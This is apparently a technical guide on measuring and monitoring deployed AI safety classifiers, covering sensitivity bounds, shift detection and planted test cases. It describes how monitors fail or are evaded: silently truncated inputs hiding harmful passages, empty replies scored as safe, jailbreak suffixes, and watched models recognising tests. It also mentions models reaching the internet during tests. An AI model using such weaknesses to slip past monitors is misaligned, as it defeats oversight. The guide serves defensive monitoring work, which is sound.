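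This works because a pilot who loses the guidance can abandon the approach and climb away. An AI operator needs a similar fallback, such as a second monitor or a queue for human review. Without one, operators who receive a warning of reduced confidence can only shut down the product or ignore the warning, and they will be tempted to lower the minimum until the warning goes away.

### Choosing the minimum from the harm of a miss

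Operators can calculate the minimum from the number of misses they are prepared to tolerate:

minimum acceptable sensitivity = 1 − (tolerable misses ÷ expected harmful messages).

If 100 harmful messages arrive each day and the operator can tolerate 20 misses, the minimum sensitivity is 80%. The operator may tolerate far fewer misses on a more dangerous topic. If two harmful messages about chemistry arrive each day and the operator can tolerate one miss every ten days, or 0.1 a day, the minimum for chemistry is 1 − 0.1/2, or 95%. The classifier's measured sensitivity for chemistry was 93%, which is too low even before the team allows for chance variation in the test. The operator would need a better classifier or another check on those messages.

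Other safeguards can lower the classifier's minimum sensitivity. If a second monitor stops half of the harmful messages that the classifier misses, the classifier can miss 40 a day and only 20 will get through, so its minimum falls to 60%. But if both monitors are weak on long messages, the second monitor's overall sensitivity is a poor guide to how many of the classifier's misses it will stop.

The number of harmful messages is uncertain too, so a cautious operator would use a high estimate. If there might be 200 harmful messages a day instead of 100, an operator who tolerates 20 misses a day needs a sensitivity of 90%.

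The operator should choose the minimum before seeing the test results, because a team that has just measured a lower bound of 73% will find it easy to argue that 70% is enough. The 35-metre limit is based on what an aircraft needs near the ground, and it stays the same when a receiver performs poorly.

### Where the analogy fails

Engineers have studied the causes of satellite errors for decades, but the original design of WAAS still raised doubts about its safety. In 2000, a panel of experts began an assessment that led to changes in several components. According to Walter and colleagues, the most important lesson was the need for validated threat models, which describe the events that could push the error above the protection level. Severe disturbances in the upper atmosphere, for example, are linked to solar activity, so engineers know when to collect data on the worst conditions.

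No comparable theory predicts how often a new kind of jailbreak will appear or how much it will reduce a classifier's sensitivity. The 81% lower bound accounts only for chance in the team's draw of 60 harmful messages. It assumes that the test cases resemble the harmful messages in live traffic and that the results are independent. If the team writes twelve versions of each of five requests, the classifier may catch or miss all the versions of a request together, and the test will provide much less evidence than 60 separate requests would. If attackers adopt a style that the test cases don't include, the classifier could pass the test every day while missing most of the attacks.

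Deliberate attacks are also a problem for aviation. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact of Spoofing of Differential GNSS Correction Messages?* warns that an attacker who forges the correction messages can cause large, unbounded errors. An AI monitor that screens for misuse faces people trying to get past it every day.

Neural networks that help land aircraft are an intermediate case. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates points on a runway in a camera image and estimates its own uncertainty. According to the paper, these estimates can be expected to be accurate only on data to which the network generalises well, so the system also uses a check based on RAIM. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The check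 can catch such errors because the points have to fit the physical geometry of a runway. The words of a message are under no such constraint, so a text classifier has no equivalent check.

An AI team can still use the lower bound, but only for the monitor's operating conditions. The lower bound is zero for a language or file format that nobody has tested, so the monitor should show reduced confidence.

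## Detecting changes in inputs and scores

Once a monitor is live, the operator needs software that detects when inputs fall outside the monitor's operating conditions. The software can check each message to confirm that the monitor returned a score, that it processed the whole message, and that the expected version produced the score. Other changes are visible only in the traffic as a whole, and detecting them requires a statistical test.

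### Checking that each score is valid

A monitor can stop scoring without producing an error. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three reasoning models, which generate hidden reasoning before they answer, to rate the risk of 100 prompts, half of them harmful, from 0 to 1. With a limit of 500 output tokens, o3 and o4-mini rated all 100 prompts and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 99, and the ratings separated harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the models returned a valid rating. The hidden reasoning counts towards the limit and used all 16 tokens, so each reply was an empty string.

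The effect of an empty reply depends on the software that reads it. Leong's code turned it into a score of 1.0, the most dangerous rating. In an earlier test with the same limit, 12 of 31 models seemed to rate every prompt as highly dangerous, and Leong first suspected their training. People notice false alarms like these, but software that turned an empty reply into "safe" would clear every message. Leong describes that setting as hypothetical and has no data on how common it is.

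A less extreme limit could be harder to notice. Half of o3's replies to simple harmless prompts contained a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with a machine-generated string of characters at the end needed 117. At 80 tokens, only 13% of the harmful prompts got a valid score, while Leong's fitted curve implies more than 99% for the harmless ones. (The two sets also differed in length, so harmfulness may not be the reason.)

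If a monitor behaved like this on 100,000 messages a day, 100 of them harmful, it would return no score for about 280 harmless messages and 87 harmful ones. Only 0.4% of scores would be missing, but nearly a quarter of the unscored messages would be harmful. The software should therefore record an empty reply as a failure, never fill in a default score, and send the message to the monitor again with a higher limit.

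The monitoring system should also reject scores outside the allowed range. Leong's code extracted ratings of 5.0 and 1945.0 from the replies of two models that were told to answer between 0 and 1.

A valid score can still describe only part of a message. In another of Leong's experiments, the software passed on only the first 1,000 characters of each text. In one set of 300 long texts, 200 had their harmful passage after that point, so the classifiers scored only the harmless text before it. To catch this, the software can compare the number of tokens the monitor received with the number in the original message. For an agent's transcript, it can compare the number of steps in the record with the number the agent took.

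Finally, the software can store the versions of the monitor and the watched model with every score and compare them with the versions used in the original tests. A version name may not be enough if another company hosts the model and can change it without renaming it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a check for hosted models in which the operator sends the same prompts to the hosted model and to a trusted copy, then counts how many substitutions would turn one reply into another. If replies from different sources differ significantly more than replies from the same source, the hosted model is probably not the expected one. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that compares how often each model picks each tool.

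### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

The operator can look for broader changes by comparing recent scores with a reference set from a period when the monitor was known to work. The usual measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance:

D = max over *x* of |F_recent(*x*) − F_ref(*x*)|,

where F(*x*) is the share of scores that are *x* or lower. Suppose that 90% of the reference scores are 0.05 or lower, but only 70 of the last 100 scores are. The gap at 0.05 is 0.20, and if no other value of *x* gives a larger gap, D is 0.20.

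Two samples of the same traffic will differ a little by chance. With *n* scores in each sample, the distance D between them exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) only 5% of the time if nothing has changed. For two samples of 100, that threshold is 0.19, so a distance of 0.20 would set off the alarm.

Leong's detector applies this test to a sliding window. After each message, it adds the newest score to the window, drops the oldest and calculates D again. The reference stays fixed because updating it with recent traffic could gradually make it include the change the detector is meant to find.

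Classifier scores are hard to handle in practice because many are identical or nearly so, with most close to 0. An earlier version of Leong's code handled ties wrongly and overstated the distance. Correcting the error changed when the alarm went off in 92 of 800 runs. A developer can catch this kind of bug by giving the detector the same scores as both reference and window and checking that D is exactly 0.

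A more basic weakness is that the KS distance is less sensitive to changes in the tails of a distribution than in the middle, according to *Distribution Shift*, a guide in the documentation for DataEval, a data-testing toolkit. Harmful messages are rare and, if the classifier works, have the highest scores, so they sit in the upper tail. The guide recommends the Anderson–Darling test for tails because it gives them more weight, but warns that the test may react to noise that doesn't affect performance.

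There is some evidence that a classifier's outputs are a good place to look for shifts. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of summarising images before testing for a change, and the outputs of an image classifier worked best overall. But that classifier gave a separate probability for each of ten classes, whereas many safety classifiers give only one number, which leaves less for the test to compare.

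An operator can run the same test on message length or any other measurable property. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With ten tests and an overall limit of 5%, each test has a limit of 0.5%.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Scores can stay the same while the messages change. For example, the averaging probe for Gemini gives an attack buried in enough code almost the same score as code alone. A test on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent texts, might still detect that the traffic now contains far more code, because similar texts tend to have similar embeddings.

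Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings by their average similarity:

MMD² = average *k*(reference, reference) + average *k*(recent, recent) − 2 × average *k*(reference, recent).

Here *k* measures the similarity of two embeddings. A common choice is *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. If the traffic hasn't changed, a recent message is about as similar to a reference message as two reference messages are to each other, and the terms cancel. A change in the traffic lowers the last average and raises MMD².

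To set the threshold, the software mixes the two sets, splits the mixture at random many times and calculates MMD² for each split. It raises an alarm if the MMD² between the original sets is higher than, for example, 95% of those results. *Model Equality Testing* and *AgentProv* both use MMD with a different *k*. In *AgentProv*, *k* is 1 if two responses come from the same prompt template and choose the same option, and 0 otherwise.

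Leong tested MMD on 120 streams in which the inputs changed completely, and it detected the change in all 120 as soon as it had a full window of 100 new inputs. This was an easy case because the window contained only changed inputs. The false-alarm rate was between 0% and 10%, depending on the classifier, but these figures are rough because each classifier had only 30 harmless windows. MMD isn't clearly better than simpler tests. Rabanser and colleagues found that a KS test on each number separately, with the Bonferroni correction, performed about as well.

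### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the operator runs the test every hour on new messages, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. This formula doesn't apply to a sliding window, because the samples overlap and the results aren't independent, but the chance of a false alarm still grows the longer the detector runs. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) points out that a simple correction for the number of tests ignores this overlap and makes the detector too cautious about raising alarms.

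They use a sequential test instead. It limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm to a chosen level, such as 5%, no matter how long it runs or how often anyone checks it.

One kind of sequential test works like a bet. Suppose half of the reference scores are above 0.02. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each message, it multiplies the stake by 1.4 if the score is above 0.02 and by 0.6 if it isn't. The software raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the traffic hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1, and by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. But if 70% of scores are now above 0.02, the stake typically grows by about 8.6% per message and reaches 20 after around 36 messages.

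The guarantee holds only if the test sets the size of each bet before it has the next score. In one intermediate version of Leong's code, the bet depended on the score it was betting on. In a simulation with nothing to detect, that version raised a false alarm in 40% of 500-step runs, compared with 0.7% after the correction. The test also needs the true reference average, and an estimate from a few hundred scores weakens the guarantee.

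For the main experiments, Leong instead ran the KS detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest distance in each, and set the threshold near the top of those 50 values. This accounts for repeated checks, but only over streams of the same length, at most 500 messages. A service with 100,000 messages a day receives 500 in about seven minutes. In Leong's harmless comparison streams, the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier. If those rates held for every 500 messages, the operator would get between 4 and 19 false alarms a day. An operator who wants fewer should set the threshold using streams that last a day or longer.

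### Leong's test of four safety classifiers

The main study tested two small classifiers based on the language model DeBERTa and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched completely to 300 from one of five collections. The collections were paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), long texts with a harmful passage, jailbreaks from public databases, and harmful requests with machine-generated endings. Each classifier was tested on each collection with 20 random orderings and windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs.

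A run counted as a success if the KS detector raised its first alarm after the switch and raised none on a comparison stream of harmless prompts. The detector succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). It raised an alarm in all 800 runs, and the other 106 failed only because of false alarms before the switch or on the harmless stream.

With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 inputs, by which time about 40% of the window was new. At 100,000 messages a day, that delay is about 34 seconds. The delay also depended on the combination of classifier and shift, so a delay measured on one classifier is a poor guide to the delay on another. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay with Llama Guard's scores was 93.9 inputs for the Singlish requests and 42.4 for the public jailbreaks, compared with 32.2 and 23.5 for one of the DeBERTa classifiers.

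Ordinary variety in the traffic caused many more false alarms. Leong set a threshold for one DeBERTa classifier using harmless prompts from a single dataset, which gave a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. On harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the rate was 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. An operator should therefore calibrate the detector on the service's own traffic, after checking that the monitor works well on it. Without that check, the reference data may include conditions in which the monitor is weak.

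Leong says the study behind the 86.8% figure measures the detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful. A classifier that works properly gives harmful prompts higher scores, so in many runs the detector may have raised an alarm because the classifier was working properly. The study also can't show how the detector would respond to a change that affects only some of the traffic. It has a single author, and the current version makes nineteen corrections to an earlier one, although they barely changed the detection rate.

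### Changes too small to detect

Suppose 5% of messages start coming from a new source and the other 95% stay the same. If the new messages have the score distribution G, the overall distribution becomes

F_new(*x*) = 0.95 × F_ref(*x*) + 0.05 × G(*x*),

so F_new(*x*) − F_ref(*x*) = 0.05 × (G(*x*) − F_ref(*x*)). Both G and F_ref lie between 0 and 1, so the true KS distance can't exceed 0.05, however strange the new messages are. Two samples of 100 need a distance of 0.19 to set off the alarm. The detector will almost always miss the change, and if it does raise an alarm, chance will have done most of the work.

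Larger samples lower the threshold. For a service with 100,000 messages a day, the formula gives these figures:

| Scores in each sample | Smallest share of traffic whose change can reach the threshold | Time to collect one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19% | 1.4 minutes |
| 500 | 8.6% | 7 minutes |
| 1,500 | 5% | 22 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1.9% | 2.4 hours |
| 3.7 million | 0.1% | 37 days |

These are best cases, in which the new messages' scores do not overlap with those of the old messages. Even then, with 1,500 scores, a 5% change only just reaches the threshold, so detection is far from certain.

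In experiments, Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests often missed changes that affected a small share of inputs. In a simulation by Leong, the KS detector with a window of 100 needed a change in about 20% of the traffic to detect it in 80% of runs. When Rabanser and colleagues altered 10% of the images, their best KS method detected the change 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% of the time with 1,000. When they altered every image, the rates rose to 64% and 84%.

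A detector can find smaller changes if it accumulates evidence for longer. CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, keeps a running total of how far scores exceed their expected level and raises an alarm when the total gets large. In Leong's simulation, it detected a change affecting 4% of the traffic after about 930 inputs. But the simulation used artificial scores, and CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear. The rate rose to about 100% in one run and hardly changed in another, and Leong did not resolve the difference.

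The last row of the table matters most for safety. In the running example, 0.1% of messages are harmful. If the classifier's sensitivity falls from 95% to 60% and nothing else changes, only the scores of those messages move, and the KS distance stays below 0.001. The operator would need at least 37 days of traffic in each sample to detect so small a shift, and ordinary changes over that period would be far larger. A test on all scores can't replace measuring sensitivity directly with planted test cases.

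If the operator knows which change to look for, a simple count is much more likely to detect it than a KS test. Suppose 1% of messages normally exceed 10,000 tokens and a new feature raises this to 5%. An alarm for five or more long messages in any batch of 100 would catch the change in 56% of batches and give a false alarm in 0.3% of ordinary ones. The operator should set up such counts for every condition in which testing found the monitor to be weak, and use the KS and MMD tests for unexpected changes.

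### What an alarm justifies saying

Many real changes in inputs are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and gave it photographs from another. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. They also found a significant but harmless difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, partly because people had drawn the sixes slightly differently.

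The distance between training inputs and live inputs doesn't reliably show how much performance has suffered, because a small distance can accompany a serious loss. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) studied an AI agent that controls the traffic lights at a simulated junction. They report that a distance of only 0.02 between the traffic patterns in training and in use could lengthen journeys by about 50%.

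After an alarm, the operator can therefore say, for example, "Since 2 p.m., the classifier's scores have differed from those in the reference period, so its measured sensitivity of 95% may not apply," but not that sensitivity has fallen or that an attack is under way. Without an alarm, the operator can say only that the detector found no change, and should add how small a change it could have detected. With a window of 100, it could have detected a change in roughly a fifth of the traffic.

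Like Nguyen and colleagues, Podkopaev and Ramdas want a warning only for harmful changes. Their test compares the error rate on live inputs with the error rate in testing, and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the difference exceeds a set tolerance. This requires correct labels for at least some live inputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describe methods with the same aim, and the first method works without labels.

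After an ordinary alarm, the operator first needs to know what changed. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, then looked at the inputs it most confidently identified as new. They also labelled some of these inputs to check whether the original classifier still handled them correctly. For a safety monitor, nearly all of the new messages will be harmless, so a team that labelled a few dozen would detect an increase in false alarms but learn little about sensitivity. The team would also see what the new traffic looks like, such as Turkish messages or pasted server logs, and could then write harmful test cases in that form.

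## Measuring live sensitivity with planted test cases

A planted test case is an input that the operator knows contains a problem and inserts into live traffic to see whether the monitor catches it. Operators need these tests because checks on inputs and scores can't show whether a monitor still catches harmful messages. A real attack that gets through goes unnoticed, whereas a missed planted case appears in the operator's records. If the planted cases resemble real problems, the share that the monitor catches is a direct estimate of its current sensitivity.

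*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tested a way of monitoring AI agents on 120 generated bundles of financial audit documents. The researchers put one deliberate error in each of 100 bundles. The results for those 100 were statistically indistinguishable from the results for the clean ones. The researchers could demonstrate this only because they knew which bundles contained errors.

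### Threat images at airport checkpoints

Almost no passengers carry bombs, so a screener who would miss one can work for years without anyone finding out. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system then tells them whether it had projected one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) forbids any earlier hint and requires a message when the screener misses a projected item.

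The system can project an item into the image of a real passenger's bag or show a complete prepared image of a bag with the item inside. The first method always uses current luggage as the background, but the result can look artificial. The second lets staff inspect each image beforehand and include harmless bags to measure false alarms. Similarly, an AI operator can add a harmful request to a copy of a recent message or write a whole message from scratch.

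*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined whether TIP scores reflect the ability to find real threats. The researchers analysed about 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, at a target rate of 2.9% of bags. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored higher on the projections also did better in the covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of passing by nearly half, after the researchers adjusted for test difficulty and item type.

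But screeners caught only 79% of items in covert tests, a lower share than for projected images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of projected images probably won't catch 90% of real threats. Planted cases may therefore be better for detecting a decline in sensitivity, or for comparing two monitors, than for measuring exact sensitivity.

An operator can measure the gap by comparing results on planted and real cases. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned such a comparison for X-ray images at the FAA. For an AI monitor, the real cases shouldn't all be attacks it caught earlier, because it would probably catch most of them again. Attacks found through user reports or audits make a fairer comparison.

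### Simulated signals in gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO's two detectors in the United States use lasers to measure tiny changes in the lengths of their arms when a gravitational wave passes. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of testing them. In a hardware injection, a laser pushes on a mirror at the end of one arm to imitate a wave, which tests everything from the mirror to the analysis software. In a software injection, researchers add a simulated signal to the recorded data. They can run many software injections without disturbing the detector, and they use hardware injections to check that the two kinds give consistent results.

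One search that makes few assumptions about the shape of a signal recovered 28 of 34 hardware injections. In another search, one injection appeared weaker than expected because a burst of noise arrived just after it. A test on clean data would not have included that burst.

For an AI monitor, the equivalent of a hardware injection is a message that enters through the product's normal interface and passes through the same logging and filtering as any other. The equivalent of a software injection is a message that the operator sends straight to the classifier. This second test is easy to repeat thousands of times, but it won't reveal that the logging software passes on only the first 1,000 characters, or that the classifier isn't connected to some of the traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports this last problem at Anthropic,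 the developer of the Claude models. A planted request in those chats could have exposed it on the first day.

Systems that inject test cases can also fail. At LIGO's Hanford site, the stream of simulated signals sometimes stopped without warning, and the team never found the cause. LIGO also uses a light sensor to measure the signal that reached the mirror. An AI operator should record whether each planted case arrived, because otherwise a fault in the test system could look like a fault in the monitor.

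Researchers also have to keep simulated signals, called injections, out of their results. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) describes public data files that mark every second in which an injection was active. These marks matter because real searches can pick up injections, as happened with one of the remnants in *Search for gravitational waves from twelve young supernova remnants* (2020).

For some tests, LIGO withheld this information from the analysts. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes a challenge with a small number of unmarked injections, "possibly zero", so the analysts couldn't assume that the data contained any. Biwer and colleagues say that LIGO has no plans for more blind injections.

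### Proof tests and hidden failures

A chemical plant may have a valve that closes automatically if the pressure gets too high. It can stay open for years, and if it sticks, the fault may go unnoticed until an emergency. Operators therefore make it close on purpose from time to time, which engineers call a proof test. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains that the probability of a hidden failure keeps rising until a test reveals the fault and someone repairs it.

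The average unavailability is the share of time for which the equipment has failed without anyone knowing:

average unavailability = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2.

The formula divides by 2 because a failure can occur at any point between tests, so on average it lasts half an interval before the next test. The formula assumes that failures are rare, that the test reveals all of them, and that repairs are quick.

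Suppose a monitor fails completely once a year. With weekly tests, its average unavailability is 1 × (1/52) ÷ 2, or about 1%. With daily tests, it is 0.14%. The classifier that screens 100,000 messages a day normally catches 95 harmful ones, so a complete failure would let through, on average, about 330 more harmful messages before a weekly test found it, but only about 48 before a daily test did. If the repair then took a full day, the 48 would rise to about 140, and more frequent testing would do little to reduce that total.

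HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* adds the rule of thumb that the rate of emergencies multiplied by the test interval should be much less than 1, so that a test is likely to find a failure before an emergency does. The classifier faces 100 "emergencies" a day, so with daily testing the product is 100. To reduce it to 0.1, the operator would have to test every 86 seconds, or 1,000 times a day. Testing a valve that often would be impractical, but 1,000 tests are only 1% of the classifier's daily traffic.

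HSE also calculates the effect of a test that covers only some of the ways a valve can fail. Its example valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years, which gives an average unavailability of 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect failures that account for 0.009 of the 0.016, reduces the unavailability to 1.5%. Even constant partial testing could not reduce it below 1.4%, because the other failures would still go undetected until the full test. For the same reason, an operator who plants only short English messages can test every minute and still not notice that the classifier has stopped catching long ones.

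### Test rate and time to alert

The formula for average unavailability suits a complete failure, which a single test can reveal. Detecting a drop in sensitivity from 95% to 60% takes more evidence, because a working classifier also misses some cases. The lower bound on sensitivity shows how much more evidence is needed. If a monitor catches all *n* planted cases, the 95% lower confidence bound *s* satisfies *s*^*n* = 0.05, so 59 catches out of 59 give a bound of 0.05^(1/59), or about 95%.

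If the operator plants 60 cases a day, collecting this evidence takes about a day. Collecting it in an hour takes about 1,400 cases a day, or 1.4% of traffic. That rate is not extreme, since airports typically project images of threats onto X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags.

| Planted cases per day | Share of traffic | Time to collect 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.06% | 24 hours |
| 240 | 0.24% | 6 hours |
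| 1,440 | 1.4% | 1 hour |

A classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% would catch all 59 planted cases only about 5% of the time, so requiring no misses would be far too strict for the example classifier. Its minimum sensitivity is 80%, and 54 catches out of 60 are enough for that.

The operator's limit of 10 additional misses required a warning within seven hours. The bound is calculated from the latest 60 planted cases, which cover six hours at 240 cases a day. Six hours after a loss of sensitivity, the calculation will therefore include only cases planted since the loss. The warning will usually come sooner. If sensitivity falls to 60%, the next 20 cases will typically include eight misses, so the number detected among the latest 60 will probably drop below 54 within two hours.

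Calculating the bound more often produces more false warnings. If a classifier that works properly has a 3% chance of failing each test, four separate tests a day would produce a false warning on about 11% of days. Recalculating the bound after every case would produce more. To limit false warnings, the operator can use a sequential test or require a second batch of cases before giving the warning.

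Testing five conditions separately, at 60 cases an hour each, would take 7,200 cases a day, or 7.2% of traffic. An operator who finds that too much could test the most dangerous topics hourly and the others once a day.

### Alerts that always fire

A monitor that catches every planted case is still useless if its alerts don't reach anyone. Users of Prometheus, an open-source monitoring tool, address this with an alert that is always active. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* gives the rule, whose condition is a constant, so it is always true. A separate service receives the alert continually and notifies staff if it stops arriving. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* lists a bad password, a firewall and a configuration mistake as possible causes. The service has to be separate because a broken alerting system can't send a warning about itself.

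GitLab's *Periodic Job Monitoring* describes a similar arrangement for scheduled tasks, in which ordinary alerts cover tasks that run too long and an outside service watches for tasks that never start. An operator should set up the same outside check for the software that plants test cases, because a day when it planted nothing could otherwise look like a day without misses.

An always-firing alert tests only the route from the alerting software to the recipient. It would keep firing even if the classifier gave every message a score of 0. To test the classifier as well, the operator can plant a blatantly harmful message every minute or so. A working classifier should almost never miss it, so a single miss justifies an alarm.

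These obvious cases don't belong in an estimate of sensitivity. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) describes software that writes rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. Its developers tested each rule on a log line built from the rule's own first keyword. They explain that a perfect score confirms that the software runs, but doesn't show that the rules would catch unfamiliar attacks.

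If people review the alarms, the test should also follow each planted case through to the reviewer's decision. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how OpenAI and Anthropic test the monitors that watch their internal agents. Both companies write transcripts that contain harmful actions and check whether the monitors flag them. GovAI notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones get past later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flags 95% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of what they see, the whole process catches only 68% of attacks.

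Filters matter a great deal when people review only a small share of flagged transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50. If people chose those 50 at random and the flags included 100 planted transcripts, the chance that a reviewer would see even one of them would be only about 5%. In practice, automated filters first narrow the set that people choose from, so a planted transcript tests the filter as much as the monitor. GovAI recommends that companies report the share of planted attacks that reach reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

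### How planted tests go wrong

Planted cases can become too familiar. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, screeners' scores on projected images rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the images, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of each library every year. For complete bag images, the European regulation requires a library large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image twice within 12 months.

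Testing a classifier with fixed weights on planted cases doesn't change it, but a developer can accidentally include those cases in the training data for the next version. The operator should therefore keep a list of planted cases and exclude them and any close copies from training. Cases also become outdated as attackers change their methods, even if the classifier has never been trained on them.

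High scores also make it harder to measure differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues found that while the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. As scores approached the maximum, those differences shrank, and in the last six months the same reliability required 189 projections. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. An operator who does this for an AI monitor should run the old and new cases together for a while, because harder cases will lower the measured sensitivity even if the monitor hasn't changed.

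Some planted cases are easy to catch because of how the team made them. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a scanner that removes passwords and other credentials from the records of AI agents. It caught all 14 planted credentials, which would give a lower bound of 81% on its sensitivity. But the developers designed those credentials to match the scanner's rules, and they say the test doesn't show whether the rules cover the credentials real agents encounter.

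Other planted cases are recognisable as tests. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners considered about a third of projected images unrealistic. Planted messages might stand out because they all come from one account or contain no spelling mistakes. A team can check for this by training a simple classifier to tell planted harmful messages from real ones. If the classifier succeeds easily, the team can look at which features it relied on and change them.

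Recognising that a case is planted matters most when the monitor is a language model or a person. A reviewing model might flag a planted transcript because it looks artificial, not because it contains misbehaviour. The watched model may also recognise the test. If the operator gives an agent a task that tempts it to misbehave and the agent behaves well, the monitor has nothing to catch, so the case should count as neither a catch nor a miss. A prepared transcript avoids this problem because it already contains the misbehaviour.

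With human reviewers, the tests also change the performance they measure. People are more likely to miss rare targets, so airports use projected threats partly to make threats more common. Screeners may be more alert while the tests are running. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who meet threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it projected nothing. Airports still need covert tests for this reason, and because projections can't test hand searches.

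Planted cases can distort the statistics on real traffic. With 1,440 planted messages a day and a sensitivity of 95%, the classifier would catch 1,368 of them in addition to the 95 real harmful messages. If the reporting software failed to remove the planted ones, harmful traffic would appear to have risen fifteenfold. The operator should record the planted cases in a protected list rather than add a marker to the messages, because an attacker who discovered the marker could pass off real attacks as tests.

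The reverse mistake is to dismiss a real problem as part of a test. In the airport study, a screener who found a projected threat had to examine the bag again without it, in case the bag also held a real one. An operator who adds a harmful request to a copy of a user's message must still screen the original.

### Auditing cleared messages

Planted cases contain only problems the team has thought of. To find others, the operator can have people read a random sample of the messages the monitor cleared, though this takes far more work than planting cases.

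When the example classifier's sensitivity falls to 60%, about one in 2,470 cleared messages is harmful. Reviewers would have to read about 7,400 of these messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one. At a minute each, that would take more than 120 hours. At the original sensitivity of 95%, only one cleared message in 19,800 is harmful, and reviewers would have to read about 59,000 for the same chance of finding one.

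Reviewers also make mistakes. If they judged one in 1,000 harmless messages harmful, a sample of 7,400 would produce about seven false findings and three true ones, so someone would have to check each finding again.

Suppose the audit confirms three harmful messages in 7,400, and reviewers confirm 60 of the classifier's alarms a day. Scaling up to all 98,941 cleared messages gives about 40 misses a day, for an estimated sensitivity of 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. But three is so few that the 95% confidence interval for the misses runs from about 8 to 117 a day, so the sensitivity could be from 34% to 88%. An audit of this size couldn't establish whether the classifier was below its minimum of 80%.

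The operator can find more misses with the same effort by sampling more heavily where they are likely. Suppose the file-upload feature has launched, and long messages now make up 5% of traffic and 44 of the 100 harmful messages a day. The classifier catches 60% of the harmful long messages, so about one in 280 of the long messages it clears is harmful. Reading about 840 of these cleared messages gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one. The team should still read some messages from the rest of the traffic, since it may be wrong about where the classifier is weak.

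A language model can do the first reading. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for security incidents in which its models had reached the internet during tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found all four incidents the company already knew about. One of them had been discovered only after an earlier search missed a set of transcripts.

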